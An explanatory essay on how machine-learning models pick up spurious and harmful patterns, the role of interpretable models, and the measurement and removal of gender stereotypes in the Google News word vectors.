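# Spurious and Harmful Patterns Learned from Data, and When Interpretable Models Expose Them

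## How models learn unwanted patterns, and what makes a model readable

Machine learning builds software from examples. To make a program that tells cows from camels or estimates a patient's risk of dying, a developer collects past cases with known answers and runs a search for a formula that reproduces those answers. The formula is the model, and the search is its training. People use such models to read medical scans, score defendants, rank job applicants and write text. The models also learn patterns that nobody wanted, such as social stereotypes, quirks of how people gathered the data, and mistakes in what people chose to measure. Some researchers argue that developers would catch these patterns more often if they used models that a person can read.

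### Fitting past examples

A model takes an input written as numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or the entries in a medical record, and uses adjustable numbers called parameters to predict a quantity called the target. Training repeatedly compares the model's predictions with the known answers, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The developer knows what the finished model should do but usually cannot specify how it should do it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed set of examples perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one training finds.

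Nothing in this procedure separates a sound reason from a convenient correlation. Whatever predicts well shrinks the error. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, show the effect with three variables. X1 is a cause, Y is the answer, and X2 is a consequence of the answer:

X1 = noise with variance s
Y = X1 + noise with variance s
X2 = Y + noise with variance 1

When s is 10, the formula that best predicts Y from both inputs is roughly 0.09·X1 + 0.91·X2. When s is 20, the weights are about 0.05 and 0.95. Training puts more than nine-tenths of the weight on X2, a consequence of Y, because X2 lies closer to Y than X1 does. The formula fails when something changes X2 without changing Y. If someone sets X2 to a million by hand, the prediction jumps to about 900,000 although Y has not moved. A formula that uses only X1 would be unaffected, but it fits the training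 data much worse. With s at 10, its average squared error is 10, against 0.9 for the formula that uses both inputs.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a real medical case with the same structure, in which a classifier of skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they already judged cancerous, so the ink reflected the diagnosis the classifier was supposed to make.

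Unwanted patterns reach a model by different routes:

- The data can record a real social stereotype or inequality. Women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so an accurate collection of photographs of chief executives shows mostly men.
- The data can contain an accident of collection. People photograph cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier can score well by labelling green landscapes "cow", and then fail on a cow at the beach.
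- The target can measure the wrong thing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied software that should find the patients with the greatest health needs. It predicted the cost of their care, and the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients.

The right fix for an unwanted pattern depends on how the model learned it. Suresh and Guttag (2019) illustrate this in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* with an invented story about two colleagues. One builds a smile detector that works badly on women because it had too few examples of them, and adding photographs of women until the sexes balance improves it. The other builds a model that scores job candidates and finds that it gives women low scores, but adding many more women to the data changes nothing. The model was trained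 to predict the ratings that people had given the candidates, which differ from the candidates' actual qualifications, so more ratings from the same people only repeated the fault.

Inputs can also mislead by acting as proxies, meaning they carry information about something else. For example, the name of an applicant's college can carry information about their race, so deleting the race column may not remove all information about race from the data.

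### Spurious patterns and harmful patterns

In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious when neither causes the other. Machine-learning researchers seldom use that definition. Bell and Wang read 287 papers on the subject and found only 12 that used a causal definition. The most common objection, raised in 126 papers, was that the pattern fails to hold in new data. Other objections were that the pattern is irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that it is harmful (80), or that a human would not use it (53). Many papers raised more than one objection. The statistical definition also covers some useful patterns. For example, the height of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but a model could predict tides reasonably well from brightness.

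In a more practical definition, a spurious pattern is a regularity that predicts the answer in the training data but has no sound connection to the task, so it fails or misleads elsewhere. Grass is a spurious pattern for recognising cows. A model trained on data containing such a pattern may not rely on it, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the word "shortcut" only when the model does.

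A harmful pattern is a regularity that may be real in the data but wrongs or endangers people when a system acts on it. Bell and Wang give the example of filters for abusive comments. Minority groups attract a great deal of abuse online, so comments that mention them are consistently more likely to be abusive. A filter that acts on this pattern will also penalize harmless comments. Audits have found filters that rate the words "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic. Better sampling would not help, because the sample is already accurate. Similarly, word vectors (lists of numbers that stand for words) learn gender stereotypes from news text. Another example is that pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others in one set of hospital records.

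Whether to act on such a pattern is a question of values. Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should return 5% women because 5% of CEOs were women, and they leave the answer to the people affected. They note that Google changed its results to show more women. Bell and Wang go further and argue that whether any pattern is spurious depends on what developers and users expect. That seems right for the image search but too strong for the cow classifier, since a classifier that misses cows on beaches is no use to anyone who wants to find cows.

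### Why held-out accuracy does not reveal them

Developers normally check a model on held-out data, examples set aside at random before training. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned the patterns described above, because the held-out examples come from the same source and contain the same patterns.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate this with pictures of stars and moons. In their training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple neural network easily sorted new images from the same source, but when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned position and ignored shape. At least three rules work on any test that keeps the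 original arrangement: judging by shape, judging by position, or counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller.

Random shuffling makes spurious patterns harder to detect. Arjovsky and colleagues point to a well-known collection of handwritten digits, which came from different groups of writers under different conditions. The popular version mixes the writers evenly between training and test sets, which removes evidence of which features stay stable from one writer to the next. Held-out tests can also miss a wrong target. If a model predicts cost when the goal is to identify illness, the held-out answers are costs too, so the model can match them closely while misjudging who is ill.

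Sometimes the test even favours the worse model. A lesion classifier that ignored the ink would score lower on held-out images, where the ink still predicts the diagnosis. In other cases, good and bad models get the same score. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. They examined production-grade systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, and changed only arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that sets the starting parameters. The resulting models scored similarly on held-out data but behaved differently on tests that imitated real use, so the shortcut a model learns can depend on chance.

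Language models in 2026 still learn unwanted patterns. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent, a language model that can run web searches and Python code, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. They put an irrelevant tag resembling a web-index label on every factual question and rewarded the agent only for correct final answers. They then added the tag to school mathematics problems, where a search is useless. The agent searched on 40.1% of the tagged problems and 0.9% of the same problems without the tag. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so scoring only the answers would have barely revealed the habit. Tags that hinted at Python had little effect; the agent had learned to search well but had made little progress on the mathematics that called for Python. Penalizing each needless tool call reduced searches to 0.2% of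 tagged problems.

Yang and colleagues found the habit without reading anything inside the model, and D'Amour and colleagues recommend similar tests, such as scoring subgroups separately, collecting data under changed conditions, or editing one detail of an input and watching the output. Such tests work on any model, but somebody has to suspect the pattern beforehand. Yang and colleagues knew about the tag because they had planted it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, observe that people often discover shortcuts by chance or intuition. For example, models could pass a popular test of whether one sentence follows from another after seeing only one sentence of the pair. The hope behind interpretability is that a person who reads the model can notice a pattern that nobody thought to test for.

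### Three things called interpretability

The word "interpretability" covers several practices, and the arguments for them differ. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) sort the research into three threads, and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) divides it in much the same way.

An interpretable model is one whose full calculation a person can read. A short list of if-then rules qualifies. So does a generalized additive model, which adds up one separate curve per input:

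g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here E[y] is the expected outcome (for a yes-or-no outcome, its probability), g is a fixed rescaling, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve fitted to one input during training. Anyone can plot the curve for age and see exactly how much age adds to the score at 50 or at 85, because the model uses that same curve to compute the score.

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards, usually because the model is too complicated to read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case against relying on these explanations. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. Even an explanation that always agrees with the model may give the wrong reasons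 for its predictions. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data. An explanation method could reproduce its predictions with the rule "arrested because they are black", although race is not an input to the model. Heatmaps that mark the important parts of an image can also be unhelpful. Rudin shows a picture of a dog for which the heatmaps supporting "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

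The remaining practice, mechanistic interpretability, studies the inside of a large model. As a neural network processes an input, it represents that input as a long list of internal numbers. Researchers look for parts of the network, or directions in the space of possible representations, that correspond to a property such as gender. They can then test the idea by ablation, which means switching the part off or removing the direction to see what changes. Two surveys, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), classify this work as post hoc because it starts from a finished model. That classification is partly fair, since sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that rewrites the internal numbers as a few features people can label, only approximate the original numbers. But ablation acts on the model itself rather than on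 a stand-in model built alongside it, which affects how far to trust the result. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) had already warned that the line between transparency and post hoc explanation is not absolute.

For data that come as tables with meaningful columns, Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, which is the usual reason given for not using them everywhere. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin found that algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and that being able to interpret the results and correct the data brought larger gains. Readable models are harder to build for pixels and raw text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the systems in use still rely on dense networks with no built-in readability, and expects analysis after training to remain important in the medium term.

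### Four conditions

Caruana, Lou and colleagues made an early, explicit argument for readable models in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, where an additive model of medical risk allows surprising patterns "to be recognized and removed". Rudin likewise holds that possible bias is much easier to detect and debate in an interpretable model than in a black box. Both claims are plausible, but they depend on more than the form of the model. The pattern must appear in a part of the model that people can read, and someone must look at it, recognise it as wrong, and be able to remove it.

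Whether a readable model exposes a mistake depends on where the mistake is. In an additive model that predicts the cost of care, every curve might look sensible, with older and sicker patients costing more, but no curve shows that cost was the wrong target. Proxies are similarly hard to spot, because a plot labelled "college" doesn't show that college can stand in for race.

Inspecting a model requires access to it. Rudin counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated to understand or if a company keeps it secret, so even a very simple formula can be unreadable to everyone outside the firm that owns it. Inspection also takes patience, because an additive model may have dozens of curves, and Rudin cites the old finding that people can handle about seven things at once.

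Recognising a pattern as wrong requires knowledge that the data do not contain. Lee and colleagues imagine a system that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, where the noun must have a gender, and chooses the masculine. Suppose that in its training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that researchers find a neuron, one unit of the network, that triggers the masculine form. The neuron may respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would be ordinary grammar. Both explanations fit the training data equally well. Even after finding the neuron, researchers need examples from outside the original source, about female doctors or men in other jobs, to tell which is right.

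Unwanted patterns are easiest to remove from an additive model, where an expert can flatten or redraw one curve without changing the others. Editing a large network is much less predictable. Lee and colleagues report that changing a single internal feature often alters several behaviours and does not reliably have the same effect on similar inputs.

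## Gender stereotypes in the Google News word vectors

Search engines, CV readers and other programs that process text need to represent the meanings of words as numbers. In 2013, researchers at Google described word2vec, a fast method for learning these numbers, called word vectors, from ordinary text, and Google published a set learned from its news articles. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) reported that these vectors contained gender stereotypes. The stereotypes are real, but the analogy in the title, which became one of the best-known examples of bias in machine learning, is poor evidence for them.

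### Learning from neighbouring words

A word embedding gives each word its own vector. The Google News embedding has a vector of 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, proposed two ways to learn such vectors. One predicts a word from the average of the surrounding words' vectors. The other, called skip-gram, predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle.

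In skip-gram every word w has two vectors. The method uses v_w when w is the word in the middle and u_w when w is a neighbour. The probability of finding a word o near w is

p(o | w) = exp(u_o · v_w) / Σₓ exp(u_x · v_w)

The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the products, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training moves through the text and adjusts the vectors so that words that occur near w get higher probabilities. For example, when it reaches "nurse" in "the nurse said she was tired", it adjusts the vectors so that "she" becomes a slightly more likely neighbour of "nurse".

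With a vocabulary of up to ten million words, that sum takes too long to compute at every step. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) replaced it with negative sampling, in which the model only has to distinguish each real neighbour from a few words drawn at random. They also merged words that often occur together into single entries, so a phrase such as "computer programmer" can have its own vector.

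Words that occur among similar neighbours end up with similar vectors, although nobody tells the method what any word means. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1, so the cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product.

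### King, man, woman, queen

Word vectors became famous because simple arithmetic on them can solve analogies. To complete "man is to king as woman is to what?", a program subtracts the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", adds the vector for "woman", and finds the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. The answer is "queen". In the same way, Madrid minus Spain plus France gives Paris.

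The formula for p(o | w) suggests why this works. The vectors sit in an exponent, so adding two of them multiplies the probabilities of their neighbours, and subtracting one divides:

exp(u_o · (v_king − v_man + v_woman)) is proportional to p(o | king) × p(o | woman) / p(o | man)

Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" changes which neighbouring words are probable. "Throne" stays about as probable as it was for "king", because it is about equally likely beside "man" and "woman". "Her" becomes more probable and "his" less probable. The resulting vector fits a word that occurs near "throne" and "her", such as "queen".

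This arithmetic does not separate the meaning of "woman" from the habits of people who write about women. If "kitchen" occurs more often near "woman" than near "man" in the news, the same step makes "kitchen" more probable too. Mikolov and colleagues tested their vectors on 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar, including a category on the relation between man and woman (brother is to sister as grandson is to granddaughter). Vectors scored better if they contained a consistent difference between male and female words, and the test did not check what else that difference contained.

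### Occupations between "he" and "she"

Bolukbasi and colleagues started with the 50,000 most frequent entries in the Google News table. They dropped entries with capital letters, digits or punctuation and those of 20 characters or more, which left 26,377 words and phrases. Then they took the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he", which they chose because both words are common and have few other meanings, whereas "man" can also mean humankind. They projected the vectors for the names of occupations onto this difference. The projection measures how far a word's vector extends along a direction, and for vectors of length 1 it equals the cosine of the angle between them.

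The occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian and socialite. Those furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher and captain. The researchers had left out titles such as "businesswoman", whose spelling shows the gender.

To test whether this order matched what people think, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked ten US crowd-workers to rate each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male, or neutral. The projections and the ratings agreed moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They also compared the word2vec embedding with one from GloVe, a different method that learns vectors from counts of words occurring together. Their GloVe embedding was trained on a crawl of the web instead of news, yet it put the occupations in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation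 of 0.81. So neither word2vec nor news text can be solely responsible for the pattern.

The vector for "nurse" lies closer to "female" than to "male", even though "male nurse" is several times more common in ordinary text than "female nurse". People tend to mention what they find unexpected, so counting these pairs would suggest that nurses are mostly men. The vector depends on all the words that appear near "nurse", not just the one immediately before it.

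### The analogy generator

An ordinary analogy question supplies three words, so whoever asks it can steer the answer. Bolukbasi and colleagues supplied only "she" and "he" and had a program search for pairs of words that differ in the same way. They scored each pair x, y by

S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

The cosine is high when the step from y to x points in nearly the same direction as the step from "he" to "she". The condition |x − y| ≤ 1 keeps the words related in meaning by requiring their vectors to be at most 60 degrees apart. Without some such limit, the highest-scoring partner for nearly any word is a very feminine word like "her".

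Ten crowd-workers rated each of the 150 highest-scoring pairs on whether it made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. According to the paper, 72 of the pairs received at least five votes as appropriate, such as queen–king and waitress–waiter, and 29 received at least five votes as stereotypes, such as sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon. However, the paper's appendix lists 29 pairs with six or more stereotype votes and another nine with five, so the stated rule gives 38 stereotypes.

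Another weakness of the ratings is that the instructions gave "doctor is to man as nurse is to woman" as an example of a stereotype, and several of the pairs with the most votes, such as registered nurse–physician, closely resemble it. But the workers also had to judge many pairs that did not resemble the example, including cupcakes–pizzas (six votes) and cosmetics–pharmaceuticals (eight votes).

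### From ten word pairs to one direction

A single pair of words is an unreliable measure of gender because words can have other uses. "Man" is also a verb and an exclamation, and people can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" one. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. They tested each pair on 100 words that crowd-workers had named as male or female by definition and 100 named as male or female by stereotype. They classified each word by whether it lay closer to the female or the male member of the pair, and got between 75% and 93% of the words right, depending on the pair. Most pairs did about as well on the stereotypes as on the definitions.

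The ten difference vectors are not parallel, so the researchers used principal component analysis to look for what they share. This method finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next such direction, and so on. One direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences, far more than any other. With ten random vectors in 300 dimensions, the share of variation declines only gradually from one direction to the next. The researchers called the dominant direction g and treated it as the embedding's gender direction.

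With g they could define direct bias, the extent to which words that ought to be neutral lean towards one gender:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|^c, summed over all words w in N

N is a list of words that should be gender-neutral, and c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1, the formula gives the average absolute value of the cosine between each word in N and the gender direction. For 327 occupation words the average was 0.08, and Bolukbasi and colleagues concluded that many occupation words have a substantial component along that direction.

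The average cosine of 0.08 only weakly supports that conclusion. It corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees, close to perpendicular, and random vectors in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05. The average also ignores whether each word leans male or female. The evidence for stereotyping comes from the order of the occupations, which people and a separately trained embedding largely reproduced.

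### Receptionist and softball

Gender can also affect how neutral words relate to each other. Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupation words onto the difference between the vectors for "softball" and "football". The five occupations closest to the softball end were pitcher, bookkeeper, receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. A pitcher plays softball, but a receptionist has no obvious connection with it, except that people associate both with women. The researchers call such a link indirect bias.

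They estimated how much of the similarity between two words comes from gender by removing gender and seeing what is left. Each vector w splits into a part along g and a remainder w⊥. Then

β(w, v) = [ w · v − (w⊥ · v⊥) / (|w⊥| |v⊥|) ] / (w · v)

The second term in the brackets is the cosine between the two remainders, so β is the share of the original similarity that is lost when the gender part is removed. Suppose two words have a similarity of 0.30 and components of 0.5 and 0.4 along g. Gender contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 of the similarity, which leaves 0.10. Rescaling the remainders to length 1 raises this to about 0.13, so β is about 0.58.

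For softball, β was 67% with receptionist, 38% with homemaker and 35% with waitress, but −1% with pitcher, whose link with softball has nothing to do with gender. At the football end, it was 31% for businessman and 2% for footballer. The measure separates the cases much as a person would. However, Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be checked against a ground truth, because nobody knows how similar "receptionist" and "softball" would be in a world without stereotypes.

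### A test copied from psychology

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) adapted the Implicit Association Test, which was designed for people. In the original test, a person sorts words into categories as fast as possible, with two categories sharing one response. Most people are quicker when flowers share a response with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairing is reversed. Psychologists treat the difference in speed as a sign of how closely the person associates the ideas. Researchers have also used the test to find associations of race with pleasantness and of gender with careers.

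The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces speed with cosine similarity. It takes two sets of target words, X and Y (such as male and female names), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (such as words about careers and about family). For each target word w it computes

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

which is positive if w lies closer to the career words. The test statistic is the total of these scores over X minus the total over Y. To judge whether it could be chance, the researchers pool the target words, divide them into two equal halves in every possible way, and count how often another division gives a larger statistic. The effect size is

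d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Caliskan and colleagues used the word lists from the original psychological studies, so they could not choose words that favored a particular result. They ran the test on GloVe vectors learned from 840 billion words of web text and repeated it on the Google News vectors.

| First pairing tested against its reverse | People | Web vectors (GloVe) | Google News vectors (word2vec) |
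|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant, insects with unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Instruments with pleasant, weapons with unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American names with pleasant, African American names with unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Maths with male words, arts with female words | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
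| Science with male words, arts with female words | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Young people's names with pleasant, old people's names with unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

The gender results are nearly the same in both embeddings. The race result is much weaker in the Google News vectors, and the age result disappears. Caliskan and colleagues point out that the news collection is smaller, about 100 billion words, so many of the names are rare in it and their vectors are noisy.

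The columns are on different scales, because d describes variation in reaction times for people and variation among words for vectors. For vectors, d also cannot exceed 2, as Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan note in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), an early draft of the same work. A value of 1.89 for careers and family therefore means that the eight male and eight female names separate almost completely, but the gap between them may still be small, since a small gap that holds for every name produces the same value.

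Caliskan and colleagues also measured how strongly the GloVe vectors for 50 occupations leaned towards female words. This measure had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015. A similar comparison for names that both men and women use, based on the 1990 census, gave a correlation of 0.84.

The association between occupations and gender is a harmful pattern rather than a spurious one. The vectors associate jobs that women mostly do with women, and this association would also appear in new data, but it can still do harm. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search for computer science students at a university, where the students' web pages differ only in their names. Because the vectors place "computer programmer" closer to "John" than to "Mary", a search engine that used them could rank John's page above Mary's.

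### Weaknesses of the association test

WEAT's results depend on the word lists chosen, and *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) proves that the test systematically overestimates bias. With contrived attribute lists, a researcher can make virtually any word appear gender-biased relative to another. Caliskan and colleagues borrowed their lists from older studies, which guards against deliberate contrivance but not against the underlying flaw. The 2019 paper also used a different measure to compare skip-gram vectors with the text they were trained on. On average, skip-gram did not make most words more gendered than they were in the text, but it did amplify gender in words that were stereotyped or gendered by definition.

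Word frequency also interferes with measurements of this kind. Valentini and Fernandez Slezak (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, found that skip-gram and GloVe vectors tend to show a male bias for common words, and GloVe vectors tend to show a female bias for rare ones. Both tendencies persisted after they shuffled the text's words at random, which destroys any real association. An occupation's measured gender bias may therefore come partly from how often its name appears. Frequency seems unlikely to explain the whole order of occupations, because it would have to follow women's share of employment closely to produce a correlation of 0.90.

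A high score is also a poor guide to what happens when software uses the vectors, as *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found. Caliskan and colleagues designed WEAT to show that vectors reproduce human associations. Later researchers began using it to predict biased behaviour, by what the 2020 paper calls "a somewhat muddy logical journey". *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) still describes WEAT as arguably the most popular benchmark for bias in word embeddings, and *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) proposes improving the test by evening out the geometry of the vectors before running it.

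### The famous analogy

The title of Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper came from the ordinary method for solving analogies, which subtracts the vector for "man" from the vector for "computer programmer", adds the vector for "woman", and finds the nearest word, "homemaker". Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the standard code never returns any of the three input words. When they removed this restriction, the nearest word was "computer programmer".

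The vectors for "man" and "woman" are similar, so subtracting one from a word's vector and adding the other moves it only a short way, and the nearest word is often the original one. When Nissim and colleagues lifted the rule against answering with a word from the question, accuracy on the standard test questions fell from 74% to 21%, mostly because the program returned the question's second word. For example, without the rule it completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "king" instead of "queen".

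The rule against returning a word from the question does no harm for "king", where the right answer is a different word, but for "computer programmer" it excludes the unbiased answer. Nissim and colleagues make the same point about the often-repeated example "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse". If the code cannot return "doctor", its failure to do so is no evidence of bias. They found that the standard method returns "gynecologist" when the question uses "man" and "woman", and "nurse" when it uses "he" and "she". Without the rule, the method returns "doctor" for both questions. "Gynecologist" is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect the sex of the patients instead of the doctors. The standard method completes "man is to doctor as dog is to what?" with "veterinarian".

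Mikolov and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they leave the words in the question out of the search, and Bolukbasi and colleagues mention the exclusion in an appendix, but readers of the headline were unlikely to know this.

Nissim and colleagues also show how easily researchers can find the bias they expect. In 2019 Manzini and colleagues reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police", after looking through the returned words for one that fitted. They had accidentally reversed the question, and their vectors had actually produced "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They corrected the error in later versions, but in five of the six examples in the next version, a search allowed to return words from the question would still have ranked one of those words above the word they reported.

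The analogy generator is less exposed to these problems because it takes only two words as input and nobody picks the question. But it can never output the same job for a man and a woman, because a pair made of the same word twice scores zero. For "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", the formula gives "nurse", "midwife", "gynecologist" or "doctors", depending on the distance limit and the size of the vocabulary. The title analogy could not have appeared among the 150 rated pairs, because "computer programmer" ranks 57,255th in frequency and the researchers had kept only the first 50,000 entries. With the full vocabulary, the formula returns "schoolteacher" for a female computer programmer.

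Nissim and colleagues do not dispute that embeddings contain human biases, and the other evidence for these biases doesn't depend on the exclusion rule. When occupations are projected onto the direction from "he" to "she", a fair vector could score zero. WEAT can also find no difference, as it did for old and young names in the Google News vectors. Both methods have faults, but they can show no bias, which the homemaker analogy cannot do when run with the standard code. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) still presents projections and association tests as the established ways to measure bias in vectors of this type.

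### What the geometry made easier

An embedding is not interpretable in the way a short rule list or a set of plotted curves is. The Google News table contains 900 million numbers, and none of its 300 columns has a label. The gender direction is a mixture of all the columns, and Bolukbasi and colleagues could find it only because they already knew that "she" and "he" differ in gender and little else.

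Still, the structure of the vectors made the stereotypes easier to find. Each row represents a word that people understand, and cosines and differences are easy to compute. Because a single direction captured most of the difference between male and female words, a researcher could place 327 occupations on one scale, compare that scale with crowd-workers' opinions, and estimate how much of the link between softball and receptionists comes from gender. The vectors were also public, so anyone could do this.

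For some years hardly anybody noticed the gender bias in the word vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote that there had been "hundreds or thousands of papers" on embeddings and their uses, and that none had recognised how sexist the vectors were. This was their impression while presenting a new finding, not the result of a systematic search, and they credit Schmidt with independently identifying the bias in 2015 and proposing a way to remove it. Even so, the gap is striking because the 2013 test set had a man–woman category, so researchers who ran it were checking the gender relation every time, but as a measure of the vectors' quality.

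People can also find this kind of stereotype without looking at any vectors. Caliskan and colleagues typed two Turkish sentences into Google Translate, "O bir doktor. O bir hemşire." The Turkish pronoun "o" does not indicate gender, but the English came back as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." Anyone who spoke both languages could have noticed this, but the geometry of the word vectors let researchers measure such stereotypes across hundreds of words at once.

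The same vector operation yields both nurse–surgeon and queen–king as pairs parallel to she–he, so it cannot identify which associations are objectionable. To separate them, Bolukbasi and colleagues needed crowd-workers' opinions and a list of words that are gendered by definition. They compiled the list by searching dictionary definitions for terms such as "female" and "husband" and reviewing the results by hand. They classed doubtful cases as neutral, and they acknowledge that the choice is subjective.

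Researchers also had to decide which biases to look for. Projecting occupations onto the she–he direction shows only how they relate to gender. When Bolukbasi and colleagues tried the direction from "whites" to "minorities", the extremes were parliamentarian, advocate and deputy at one end and butler, footballer and socialite at the other, but they left the subject to future work. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) presents a method that lists an embedding's associations automatically, without a researcher naming the stereotype beforehand. Crowd-workers confirmed that most of the associations it found in three public embeddings matched human stereotypes. The method makes biases much easier to find, although people still have to judge the list.

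A direction is also something a programmer can subtract, and Bolukbasi and colleagues went on to subtract this one.

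## Removing the gender direction from word vectors, and what remained

Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to remove gender from words like "nurse" and keep it in words like "queen". Their method, hard debiasing, edits vectors after training, so anyone could apply it to the published Google News vectors. It worked well by their own measures, but three years later *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that most of the gender information was still in the edited vectors.

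### Hard debiasing step by step

The method needs the gender direction g, which the researchers had found from ten word pairs such as she–he, and a list of words that should keep their gender. They used dictionary definitions to choose 218 such words, then trained a classifier on that list to find similar words in the rest of the table, which brought the total to 6,449. They treated every other word as neutral.

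The neutralising step removes the gender part of each neutral word's vector and rescales the rest to length 1:

w_g = (w · g) g
new w = (w − w_g) / |w − w_g|

Every neutral word now has a cosine of exactly 0 with g, so the embedding's direct bias is 0 too.

Neutralising does not put "babysit" at the same distance from "grandmother" and "grandfather", because those two words also differ in ways that lie outside g. The equalising step makes the members of such a pair identical except for gender. For a pair a and b with mean μ:

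ν = μ − μ_g
new a = ν + √(1 − |ν|²) · (a_g − μ_g) / |a_g − μ_g|

The formula for b has the same form. ν is the average of the two word vectors with its component along g removed. The fraction on the right equals g for one word and −g for the other, and the square root brings each vector to length 1. A neutral word n has no component along g, so n · a = n · ν = n · b, and n is equally similar to both. Without subtracting μ_g, "male" and "female" would end up with the same vector, because both lie on the female side of zero in the Google News vectors.

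Equalising also erases some legitimate differences, such as the use of "grandfather" but not "grandmother" as a verb. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offered a softer version that balances removing gender against keeping all similarities between words close to their old values, but it removed less of the stereotyping.

### The results after debiasing

Removing the gender direction lowered the share of the 150 best "she–he" analogies that crowd-workers judged to be stereotypes from 19% to 6%. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "physician", and sensible pairs such as ovarian cancer–prostate cancer remained.

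Much of this improvement follows from how the method works. Once the method has equalised "she" and "he", their difference points exactly along g. The difference between two neutral words has no component along g, so the analogy generator gives every pair of neutral words a score of zero. Any stereotyped pair that remains must include a word from the gendered list. The program returns "physician" because it is the neutral word closest to "doctor", and the program may not return "doctor" itself.

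The vectors stayed useful after the gender direction was removed. Their scores went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1 on two tests of whether related words have similar vectors, and stayed at 57.0 on a standard analogy test. Among the five occupations nearest softball on the line from softball to football, "infielder" and "major leaguer" replaced "receptionist" and "waitress", but "bookkeeper" remained, in fourth place.

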